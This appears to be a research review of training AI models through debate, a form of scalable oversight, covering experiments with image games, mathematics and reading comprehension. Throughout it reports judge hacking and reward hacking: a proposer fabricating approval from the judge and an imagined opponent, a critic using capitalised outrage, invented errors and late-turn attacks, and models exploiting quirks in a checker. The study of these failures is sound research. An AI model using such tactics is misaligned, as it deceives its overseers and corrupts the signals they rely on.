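Best-of-N also treats each question separately, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn a trick that fools the judge on one question and reuse it on all the others. The study therefore can't test for what the team calls "universal judge-hacking", which may be the most important risk in training.

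Arcadia Alignment's claim that a protocol must succeed under best-of-N to succeed in training seems too strong, because training can also teach a critic to find flaws that 50 samples would rarely contain. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a critic together on factual writing and code, and found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one. Kenton and colleagues likewise report that the main benefit of debate appeared during training. Neither finding contradicts the null result, which comes from selection alone.

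## An image game in which optimization pressure can be set exactly

Experiments with language models only sample arguments, so they rarely find the most convincing lie a judge would accept. In a small enough game, a program can find it by checking every move. In August 2026, researchers remade the 2018 digit game to allow this and measured accuracy as optimization pressure on the evidence rose from zero to the maximum possible.

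### Four cells out of 36

The remake divides each image into 36 cells. The judge, a small neural network, sees only four of them and assigns a probability to each of ten classes, such as the ten digits. The players see the whole image. Without a debate, one player names a class and picks all four cells. In a debate, the proposer names a class, the critic tries to lower the judge's confidence in it, and each picks two cells. Players can't lie about a cell's contents, but they can mislead the judge by choosing which cells it sees.

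The experimenters trained the judge on random sets of four cells, called masks, and then froze it. The players needed no training, because a program worked out their best moves by minimax search, which assumes the opponent always makes its best reply.

The proposer chooses its own class, so this is an open-proposal debate and the gold score is proposer accuracy (the experimenters call it selection accuracy). The remake also adds a single-player baseline. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels. In their four-pixel version, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, while the honest player won 85.2% of debates. A single player choosing the pixels might have done as well, but they didn't test this.

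The images come from three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each has a "whitened" variant, which gives every class the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. This removes the simplest cues, so the judge has to rely on more complicated patterns.

### Setting the pressure with a quantilizer

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. It copies the base distribution when q is 1 and approaches a pure maximizer as q shrinks.

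In the image game, the base distribution is a uniform choice among all masks. There are

36 × 35 × 34 × 33 / 24 = 58,905

ways to choose four cells from 36. A quantilizer makes each mask in the top fraction 1/q times as likely as before and never picks the rest, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is exactly

KL = ln(1/q)

Choosing from the top 10% therefore takes 2.3 nats, and always choosing the best mask takes ln 58,905, or about 11 nats. For comparison, Arcadia Alignment's best-of-20 selection applied at most about 2 nats.

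The single player ranks the masks by the judge's confidence and names the class with the highest average score over the top fraction. It then shows the judge a random mask from that fraction. In a debate, each player ranks its moves by how well the game should go afterwards and picks at random from the best few. The experimenters can set the two players' strengths separately. But even a weak player calculates exactly how the rest of the game will go, so it doesn't play much like a weak human.

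"Zero pressure" means that the player chooses cells at random instead of selecting evidence. The player still names the class with the highest expected score from the judge, averaged over all 58,905 masks, because a random class would be right just 10% of the time.

Quantilizers guarantee that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm from any kind of mistake is at most 1/q times as high. This guarantee is too weak to help here, because the judge is wrong on 44% of random masks on whitened Fashion-MNIST. Once q falls below 0.44, which corresponds to 0.8 nats of optimization pressure, the guarantee allows the judge to be wrong every time.

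*Another view of quantilizers* connects quantilizers to Goodhart's law. A proxy can have a small average error over the base distribution and still be badly wrong about a few rare options, which a maximizer will find. The frozen judge fits this description well because it was trained on random masks, while the players show it masks they have selected.

### Accuracy against a frozen judge

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 10,000 test images. The first column of results shows the judge's accuracy on a single random mask, and the other columns show the proposer's accuracy. In the debates shown, the players take turns revealing one cell at a time. When each player reveals both its cells at once, the results differ by at most about 0.3 points.

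| Dataset | Judge, one random mask | Zero pressure | Single player, full pressure | Debate, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 71.9 | 93.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 44.3 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

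The single player's accuracy falls on all six variants, by between 3.1 and 22.8 points. It falls almost steadily from the start and never rises more than 0.17 points above its value at zero pressure. Suppose an image shows a 4, and most masks make the judge rate 4 as somewhat more likely, but one unusual mask makes it rate 9 as almost certain. A player that averages over all the masks will name 4, while a player that can choose the most convincing mask will name 9.

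Optimization pressure hurts debate much less than it hurts the single player. At full pressure, debate ends between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its zero-pressure value, and beats the single player by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But some overoptimization remains. On every variant, debate does best at an intermediate pressure and then declines, and on three it ends below its zero-pressure value. The largest decline from the peak is about 4.6 points, on whitened CIFAR-10.

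Even at its best, debate improves only slightly on the zero-pressure result. With equally strong players, the largest gain is 2.9 points on whitened Fashion-MNIST, followed by 1.9 on MNIST and less than one on each of the other four variants. The search is exact, but each variant had only one frozen judge, so the smallest gains might disappear if another judge were trained.

When the experimenters showed the judge the four cells that best supported the answer of a classifier trained on whole images, it was right 96.8% of the time on whitened Fashion-MNIST, compared with 73.6% under debate. They treat this gap as room for better selection of evidence. However, it may only show that someone who knows the answer can lead this judge to it. The judge seems just as easy to lead to a wrong answer, since the four cells that make it most confident support the wrong class on about half of these images.

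### Why judge accuracy follows a different curve

The judge sees only one mask. At zero pressure that mask is random, so the judge is right 58.0% of the time on whitened MNIST, although the player's answer is right 94.7% of the time. As pressure increases, the single player shows more informative masks and judge accuracy climbs to 79.5%. It then drops to 71.9% as the player finds masks that mislead the judge. At full pressure the judge and the player are right equally often, because the player names whatever class the judge favours on the chosen mask.

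Judge accuracy rises and then falls on five of the six variants, and rises all the way on the sixth, plain MNIST. The peaks come 78% to 95% of the way to full pressure, presumably on a logarithmic scale, which would put them at roughly 8.6 to 10.4 nats. An experiment that stopped at 2 nats and measured only judge accuracy would show steady improvement while the player's answers were already getting worse.

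The difference also matters for anyone hoping to limit pressure with a quantilizer. *when to use quantilization* argues that copying the base distribution is often best, and that selection helps only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. A moderate amount of selection improves judge accuracy on most variants, but it essentially never improves the single player's own answers, for which the safest setting is no selection.

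In debates between unequal players, the accuracy of the proposer's answers and the accuracy of the judge move in opposite directions. A stronger critic makes the proposer's answers slightly more accurate on every variant except when players alternate cells on whitened CIFAR-10, where it makes no difference. But it makes the judge less accurate, because it uses its two cells to weaken the case for the proposer's class, which is usually the right one. A stronger proposer makes the judge more accurate. An experimenter who measured only judge accuracy would conclude that the stronger critic was harmful, even though it improves the answers a developer would use.

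### Training the judge as well

In a second set of experiments, the judge learned from the games. At each step, the players searched for their best moves against the current judge, which then took one training step towards the correct class. This training requires the correct answers, as Irving and colleagues had warned, and the researchers who ran these experiments accept that it isn't realistic oversight. However, debate theory assumes that only computing power limits the judge, and a judge that treats hand-picked evidence as random has another weakness. Training removes much of that weakness, so these experiments can test whether debate has any other advantage.

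Once the judge was trained, debate no longer meaningfully beat the single player. When the judge could see the proposer's class, the results were as follows, with ranges covering three scoring rules:

| Proposer accuracy (%) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Single player | 94.4 | 75.5 |
| Debate, two cells at a time | 93.4–94.1 | 75.4–76.2 |
| Debate, alternating single cells | 88.3–88.9 | 65.5–67.5 |

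The experimenters have no clear explanation for why alternating cells did worse. The judge had mostly learned to believe the proposer, but less so when the visible cells contradicted the claim. Hiding which player had revealed each cell made little difference unless the judge also could not see the proposer's class. In that case, knowing who revealed each cell raised judge accuracy on MNIST from 87.0% to 92.3% in debates with two cells at a time.

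In one of the two designs that failed, the critic also had to name a class. It often named the same class as the proposer, and then neither player had any reason to show useful cells. On MNIST, the judge was right only about 58% of the time if it couldn't see the named classes, while proposers were right 88% to 94% of the time. Making the critic wait until all the cells were visible before naming its class largely fixed the problem.

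In the other, the judge learned only to classify the proposer's answer as right or wrong. Its training loss fell steadily, but with ten of the thirteen judges, proposer accuracy dropped to about 10%, which is chance level.

The players searched every move in the frozen-judge experiments, but they no longer did so when the judge was trained, to save time. The single player chose from 1,296 random masks, which is about 6.2 nats by the best-of-N formula, well below the earlier maximum of 11 nats. Some of its recovery might therefore come from weaker optimization.

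But a follow-up experiment suggests that the training itself mattered. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, a single player with a trained judge was right 73.6% of the time when the player searched 324 masks and 76.6% when it searched 1,296. A similar judge trained on random masks, with its predictions averaged over all of them, reached only 64.6%. On CIFAR-10, raising the search from 144 masks to 1,296 increased accuracy from 44.9% to 47.0%. More pressure improved accuracy in both cases, whereas it had reduced accuracy with the frozen judge. Each curve has only two points, and each point had its own judge, so we can't tell where the improvement would stop.

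### Is the critic only a regularizer?

The experimenters conclude that the critic acts mostly as a regularizer (something that stops a model from exploiting quirks in its training signal). In their view, it keeps the proposer away from the rare masks that fool the judge but adds little information of its own. This would explain why debate stays close to the zero-pressure result and why its advantage disappears once the judge is harder to fool. It would also mean that the experiment does not support the complexity-theory argument for debate.

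Some of the protection may not require an opponent, because a proposer in a debate controls only two of the four cells, while a single player controls all four. If the proposer picks both cells at once, it has 630 possible pairs, so its choice of evidence can contribute at most 6.4 nats. A mask that fools the judge may need four particular cells, and the proposer can't complete it alone, even if the other two are random. A stronger critic improved the answers only slightly, which fits this explanation. A useful summary would compare the single player, a proposer whose other two cells are random, and a full debate. The experimenters' grid of player strengths already includes the case with two random cells.

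The regularizer explanation fits this game well, but random evidence is unusually informative here, which limits how far the explanation generalizes. On MNIST, averaging the judge's predictions over every mask raises accuracy from 60.6% to 93.5%, which leaves a critic little to add. Averaging might also have produced much of the gain that Irving and colleagues reported over random pixels. In an earlier replication of their game, a classifier trained only on debate verdicts became more accurate than the verdicts, probably because some of the errors cancelled out.

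The experimenters point out that most real questions are different, since random lines from a book rarely answer a specific question about it. An invented example shows how a critic could add information in such cases. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one of the 36 cells is decisive. Whenever the judge sees that cell, the judge assigns the true answer a probability of 90%. Another cell is misleading, and if the judge sees it without the decisive one, the judge assigns the false answer 95%. If the judge sees neither, the false answer still gets 60%.

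A random mask contains the decisive cell only one time in nine, so the true answer averages about 42% over all masks, and a zero-pressure player names the false one. A single player at full pressure also names the false answer, since 95% beats 90%. In a debate, the critic would respond to the false answer by revealing the decisive cell, leaving the proposer with 10%. The proposer does better by naming the true answer and revealing that cell itself, so debate is the only one of the three methods that gets the question right.

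This example satisfies a condition from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), a theoretical study inspired by the original pixel game. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate leads to the truth if the answer depends on no more features than each player can reveal, because either player can then reveal everything that matters. Their judge interprets each feature correctly but, much like the frozen judge, makes no allowance for why a player chose to reveal it. In the image game, the guarantee would hold only if the class depended on at most two cells. That is rarely true of a photograph or a handwritten digit, so it is not surprising that debate produced few decisive pieces of evidence there.

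The game also leaves out arguments. The experimenters suggest that debate may help most when a judge has the evidence but lacks the computing power to work out what it means. As a minimal test, they let players attach a one-bit signal to each cell, which is a weak substitute for an explanation in words. The players mostly used it to repeat the proposer's class, which the judge could already see, and accuracy barely changed.

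The evidence from text is more favourable to debate. On the reading-comprehension questions, where a few random lines would seldom help, judges became more accurate as debaters got better at choosing quotations. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate raised a language model's peak accuracy above the single-player baseline and prevented accuracy from falling later. Regularization could also explain some of the higher peak, since a proposer that avoids hacking the judge can keep learning longer.

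## Reinforcement learning on open models: better answers from a worse judge

Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) used reinforcement learning to train open-weight language models to debate mathematics problems, so that the debaters could learn tactics that sampling would rarely produce. As training went on, the proposer's answers became more accurate even though the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The critic had learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

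### Propose, critique, decide

Wells and colleagues call their protocol propose-critique-decide. The proposer writes a solution, the critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. In the two-turn version, the debate ends after the critique. In the four-turn version, the proposer writes a rebuttal and the critic responds to it, so the critic speaks last in both versions. Each player also reasons privately before its first turn.

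They preferred this to a debate between two proposals because debaters who could choose their own answers often reached essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about superficial details.

The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in one set of runs and the same Qwen model as the debaters in another. Both sets of runs compared the two forms of debate with a single-player baseline and with RLVR.

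Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, or 512 in total. The training algorithm reinforced solutions based on each proposer's reward minus the average reward of the eight proposers that answered the same question. It did the same calculation separately for the critics.

### Proposer accuracy rises and judge accuracy falls

Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in all the runs. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate finished between the baseline and RLVR, as Wells and colleagues had expected. With the Qwen judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

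In the four-turn debates, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. This is the critic hacking described earlier. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, usually for being incomplete or falling short of a full proof. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to say in its first critique that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn. This left the proposer with nothing to rebut in its own turn and no chance to respond to the final attack.

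They blame the critic's one-sided incentive and the fact that it speaks last. They expect the same pattern in other models and tasks because both judges showed it. Kenton and colleagues reached a similar view from their own training runs, where they had to limit the length of critiques to keep the critic from dominating.

Some of the judge's rejections may be more reasonable than they look. The answer key covers only the final answer, while the critic was attacking the argument. A short solution can reach the right number and still have gaps, and a judge asked whether the solution is valid could fairly object to them. This would explain some of the disagreement with the answer key, but it would hardly explain why the critic attacks everything.

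Possible repairs include penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded, and having both players write their final statements at the same time. Wells and colleagues don't know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or whether each one would just expose a subtler failure.

### Learning from a judge that rejects most answers

A proposer can learn even from a judge that rejects most of its correct answers. Training compares answers to the same question with each other, so the overall acceptance rate cancels out.

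Suppose a proposer answers a question eight times, four of them correctly, and the judge accepts only one answer, which is correct. The accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the average is 0.125. Subtracting the average leaves +0.875 for the accepted answer and −0.125 for each rejected one. The algorithm therefore makes the accepted answer more likely and the other seven slightly less likely, including three that were correct. The correct answers total 0.875 − 0.375 = +0.5 and the wrong ones total −0.5, so the proposer moves towards correct answers even though it lost seven of the eight debates.

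The judge won't always pick out a correct answer like this, so we need to look at the average over many groups. The table uses the acceptance rates from the earlier example of a judge before and after hacking, again with four correct answers out of eight.

| Judge | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Average reward | Average signal for a correct answer | Average signal for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
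| At the start | 80% | 30% | 0.55 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| After critic hacking | 30% | 5% | 0.175 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| After proposer hacking | 95% | 70% | 0.825 | +0.125 | −0.125 |

The harsh judge and the lenient judge give the proposer the same average signal, because for both of them a correct answer is 25 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, J:

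J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers in *Checking the Checkers*. They note that when the algorithm subtracts the group average, as this one did, errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct scale the training signal by exactly J.

If 90% of the proposer's answers are right, the harsh judge in the table reaches the correct verdict only 36.5% of the time. A coin flip would be correct more often, but its J is zero, so it would give the proposer no training signal. A judge whose accuracy falls steeply on an easy dataset can therefore still provide a useful training signal.

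Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled correct and incorrect solutions mathematically as competing populations. Their model predicts that correct solutions spread whenever J is positive. A smaller positive J slows the spread but doesn't change the outcome. When J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and when J is negative, it gets worse until it is always wrong. To test this, they used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. Accuracy switched from rising to falling at about J = 0.

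In the same experiments, wrongly rejecting good programs did slightly less damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. If the same is true of debate, critic hacking would harm the proposer somewhat less than proposer hacking that reduces J by the same amount. The results also show that noise can lower accuracy in a training run of fixed length, whatever its effect in the long run.

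### When the proposer would stop improving

If the critic became successful enough, learning would almost stop. When the judge rejects all eight answers in a group, they get the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves zero for each. *LEEPS* (2026), a method for choosing training questions, classes these as trivial prompts and tries to avoid spending computation on them. With the harsh judge in the table, about 20% of groups would have every answer rejected. If the critic improved until the judge accepted only 3% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones, 87% would. A correct answer would still be six times as likely to win as a wrong one, but the average signal would be a twentieth of what it was at the start. Many training algorithms also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which partly compensates when acceptances are rare but can't help when there are none.

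It would be worse if correct answers were easier to attack than wrong ones. For example, a careful solution with many steps may give the critic more to attack than a short, confident guess. If the judge accepted 5% of the careful solutions and 10% of the guesses, J would be −0.05 and training would favour guessing. Because the critic keeps learning, J can change during training, so it may be positive at step 100 and negative by step 1,000.

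J also has to be positive among answers to the same question. A judge could accept half the answers to each easy question, regardless of correctness, and none to hard questions. If most answers to easy questions are right and most answers to hard ones are wrong, correct answers win more often across the whole dataset, so J is positive overall. But J is zero within each question, so the proposer can't learn from the judge which answers are right.

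Finally, the judge's errors may depend on a feature of the answer that the proposer can control. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to trigger this error, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. In another case, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. A critic that attacks every answer equally harshly gives the proposer no such feature to exploit, which may be why the proposer's mathematics kept improving. If some style of writing protected a solution from attack, the proposer would probably learn that style, whether or not it made the solution better.

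### How far to trust the rise in accuracy

Wells and colleagues call their results signs of life and advise readers not to update too strongly on them. They plotted one random seed, so they can't say how much of the runs' ranking is due to chance. They were also hoping for a positive result and put more work into the debate prompts than the single-player baseline prompts. The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, and Wells and colleagues haven't tested what happens without it.

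The dataset is another problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model had largely saturated MATH before training, both at solving the problems and at judging solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish a solution within the limit, which almost any training on these problems could teach.

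Qwen models can also improve on MATH for reasons that have little to do with the reward. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the Qwen model had seen the problems before, because it could reconstruct more than half of them when given the first 60% of each. Wells and colleagues used a newer Qwen model, which may not behave the same way. Still, a rise in accuracy in every run is weak evidence that the proposer learned anything from the judge.

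The gap between debate and the baseline is better evidence, because the token limit and any earlier exposure to the problems affected both. But the gap appeared only with the Llama judge, with one seed and unequal effort on the prompts. The much steeper rise in wrongful rejections is harder to explain away, especially since it appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic caused it.

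Llama 3.1 8B may have been unusually easy to mislead, and Wells and colleagues did not spend much time adapting it to the task. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on a single player only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The judges above that level, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are far stronger than Llama 3.1 8B. A better judge might resist angry language for longer, but the slow decline of the Qwen judge suggests that ability alone doesn't solve the problem.

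The most important missing comparison is with a static critic, which writes critiques but does not learn. Without it, we can't tell whether the proposer benefits from training against an improving opponent or just from the judge seeing some criticism. If proposers trained against a static critic were equally good, training the critic would only have harmed the judge. This is a real possibility, because Arcadia Alignment found no significant benefit from optimizing the critic by selection.

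Wu and colleagues found the opposite in their work on code. Their static critic kept suggesting minor variations on the same tests, and the generator learned to escape detection by writing simpler or shorter programs without fixing the bugs. But an external validator checked the critic's claims, so the critic could not gain by inventing a fault. The training that made their critic more useful might make a critic more deceptive if the only check is a persuadable judge.

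These gaps are fairly cheap to fill. Wells and colleagues estimate that training on four-turn debates costs about $2.50 per step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. Running four experimental conditions with three seeds each would cost about $3,000. It has been harder to find a dataset that has reliable answers and that large open models have not already mastered.

### Rewarding the second player for accuracy

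Debate doesn't have to give the critic a one-sided incentive. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, the second player does best by judging claims accurately. They designed the protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into so many difficult parts that its opponent can't find the faulty one.

The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, splits it further, and continues until it reaches a claim simple enough for a trusted checker to settle. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the theory, explains that honesty is rewarded at equilibrium even if the two players have similar computing power. The result assumes stability, which roughly means that an argument's conclusion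 should not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, a paper from an AAAI symposium, trained language models to play this game. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer to a reading-comprehension question from QuALITY was correct. The prover and the estimator both began as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but had separate weights. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash acted as the trusted checker, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

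Guan and Hou trained the estimator and prover for up to 100 iterations. In each one, they updated the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores zero. Every fifth iteration, they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

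Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score was very noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator rated them all close to 0.5. An 8-billion-parameter version took four days to run 120 iterations and showed no clear improvement either.

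Guan and Hou compare these results with what the theory requires. The theory requires a well-calibrated estimator, but theirs did not become calibrated. It also requires stable arguments, but the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim. Both players should respond well to each other, but the prover hardly changed. The checker should be reliable, but its noisy verdicts produced rewards only weakly related to correctness. They conclude that models may not be able to reach a good equilibrium through training, even if one exists in theory.

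They describe the failure as structural rather than a result of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The prover's KL divergence from its starting policy stayed almost flat, so the runs applied hardly any optimization pressure. With one update every five iterations, the smallest prover had at most 20 updates, and the penalty also held it back. A prover that barely changed can't have learned to exploit the estimator, despite the claim in the abstract that agents did so. These runs would all be near the start of a Goodhart curve. They also reported calibration and reward, but not how often the debates ended with the right answer.

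A simpler explanation, suggested by the paper's own limitations, is that the models were too small to break a long story into sensible claims. The debates were also too short for the obfuscated arguments that the protocol is meant to prevent, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. They recommend first finding leaf claims that a program can check exactly, then training the estimator alone until it is calibrated, and only then training the prover against it.

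## Google DeepMind's training runs: a peak and fall without a critic, a plateau with one

Guan and Hou's models were too small to learn much from debating. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did not have this problem when they trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, and they published their results in August 2026. When they trained it against a judge without a critic, the result was a typical Goodhart curve, in which the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead.

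### One model in two roles

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems correctly. The policy started slightly below this level and soon overtook it. The experimenters wanted a judge weaker than the policy because they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next.

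The problems came from a private dataset and resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The experimenters trained on half of the problems and measured the accuracy figures below on the other half, which they kept for validation. Among the main runs, only the RLVR run used the answer key for rewards.

In each debate, one player proposed a solution and the other critiqued it. In some runs, the proposer could also write a rebuttal. Both players could reason privately before writing. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the players split the reward in proportion to the votes.

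The same model played both roles under different instructions. For each training problem, the algorithm picked one turn at random and generated everything before it once, so that all versions of that turn would start from the same point. It then sampled several versions, continued each one to a verdict and compared the rewards. This meant comparing either several critiques of the same solution or several solutions, each with a critique written for it.

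### The two curves

In the baseline, the reward climbed throughout training. Accuracy peaked early and then declined. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the verdicts track correctness, fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy improved more slowly and held steady from about 40% of the way through training.

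| Training method | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% |

To put debate's gain in context, Kenton and colleagues divide it by the gap between the baseline and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy that the baseline lost by learning from a judge instead of an answer key. The absolute gain is small, about one extra correct answer per 47 problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the gain comes from the judge staying harder to fool, which lets the proposer keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to win.

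### How the single player fooled the judge

The baseline proposer learned to add comments to its solutions that read as though the judge, or an opponent called Bob, had already checked and approved the work. About 90% of its solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The tactic may have come from the prompts, which described the task as a debate with Bob even though no Bob took part in the baseline runs.

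The proposer also took an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile the judge became less careful. Its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it tended to repeat the proposer's steps without checking the assumptions behind them.

One problem from late in training concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters might or might not still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next.

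But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k letters remain on the pile, there are k + 2 possibilities instead of one, so the correct total is 704. After giving its wrong answer, the proposer made up approval from Bob and the judge and added several remarks about wanting to be rewarded. The real judge repeated the argument for 128 and accepted it.

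### Choosing when to stop

Kenton and colleagues consider the plateau more important than the higher peak. A developer without the answer key could not have found the checkpoint where the baseline reached 72.6%, but could have stopped debate training anywhere on the plateau and got nearly the best accuracy available.

A developer would have some clues that the baseline had gone wrong. Anyone who read a few transcripts would notice a proposer that impersonates the judge in nearly every solution, and a program could track the length of the judge's explanations. A set of labelled problems would also help, even one too small to train on. With 400 problems, the standard error of an accuracy of 75% is about 2.2 percentage points, so a developer could detect a ten-point fall but not a two-point one. The plateau is therefore most valuable when the hacking is subtle or the decline is slow, and on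 tasks where nobody can label even a few hundred answers.

### What the critic learned

The critic often conceded that a solution was correct at the start of training, but rarely did by the end. Its default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while an alternative prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the proposer. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both prompts, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected the answer.

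It developed two main strategies. The first was to point out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. The second was to nitpick the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. Nitpicking sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

A good critique from this stage concerns the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower bound on one quantity, assumed the quantity could reach it, and got an answer of about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97. The critic correctly explained in under 100 words that no three positive numbers reach the bound, and the judge rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic invented an inconsistency in a correct solution to a logarithm problem. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

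The proposer did not learn to impersonate the judge in these debates, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In a post about the work, however, Kenton and colleagues regard some of the critic's behavior as judge hacking. Alongside its real objections, the critic wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of some catastrophic flaw.

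Training also overrode instructions to be dishonest. In some runs the experimenters told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and finish with a wrong answer. Its accuracy began much lower but recovered to a similar peak with and without a critic. In the baseline this took about 20% of the training steps. The experimenters think ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win.

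With a weakened judge, they also told the critic to steer the judge toward the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors, which training did not correct, and the judge believed them. The proposer's peak accuracy was still about the same. This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues describe it as a relatively mild test. A model that has just been told to be wrong can ignore the instruction as soon as following it lowers its reward. These runs don't test a model that learned deceptive habits in earlier training, which might not drop them so easily.

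### Had the players stopped learning?

To check whether the players were still improving, the experimenters paired each proposer checkpoint with critics from 5% of training earlier and 5% later. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, there was no consistent trend and no clear sign that the players were cycling through the same strategies.

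These matches fit the accuracy curve, which flattens at about the same point. But each checkpoint played only its near neighbours, so a slower cycle is still possible. For example, a critic from the end of training might lose to a proposer from the middle.

The plateau may partly reflect limited training. If both players stopped learning 40% of the way through training, the remaining 60% may have put little extra pressure on the judge. The proposer also had a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and about half of each batch, so by a crude count it received only an eighth as much training per step. By that count, a whole debate run would correspond to roughly the first 12% of a baseline run, which may be too early for much hacking.

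Slow training probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The debate proposer reached a higher accuracy than the baseline ever did, so it was not simply at an earlier point on the same curve. Debates also went wrong when the critic had no word limit, and verdicts deteriorated much faster with a weaker judge. If those runs used similar settings, there was enough training for hacking to appear. Running the baseline at debate's lower learning rate for several times as many steps would show how much the difference matters.

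### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker judge, turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve a problem itself. The baseline hacked this judge faster. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order.

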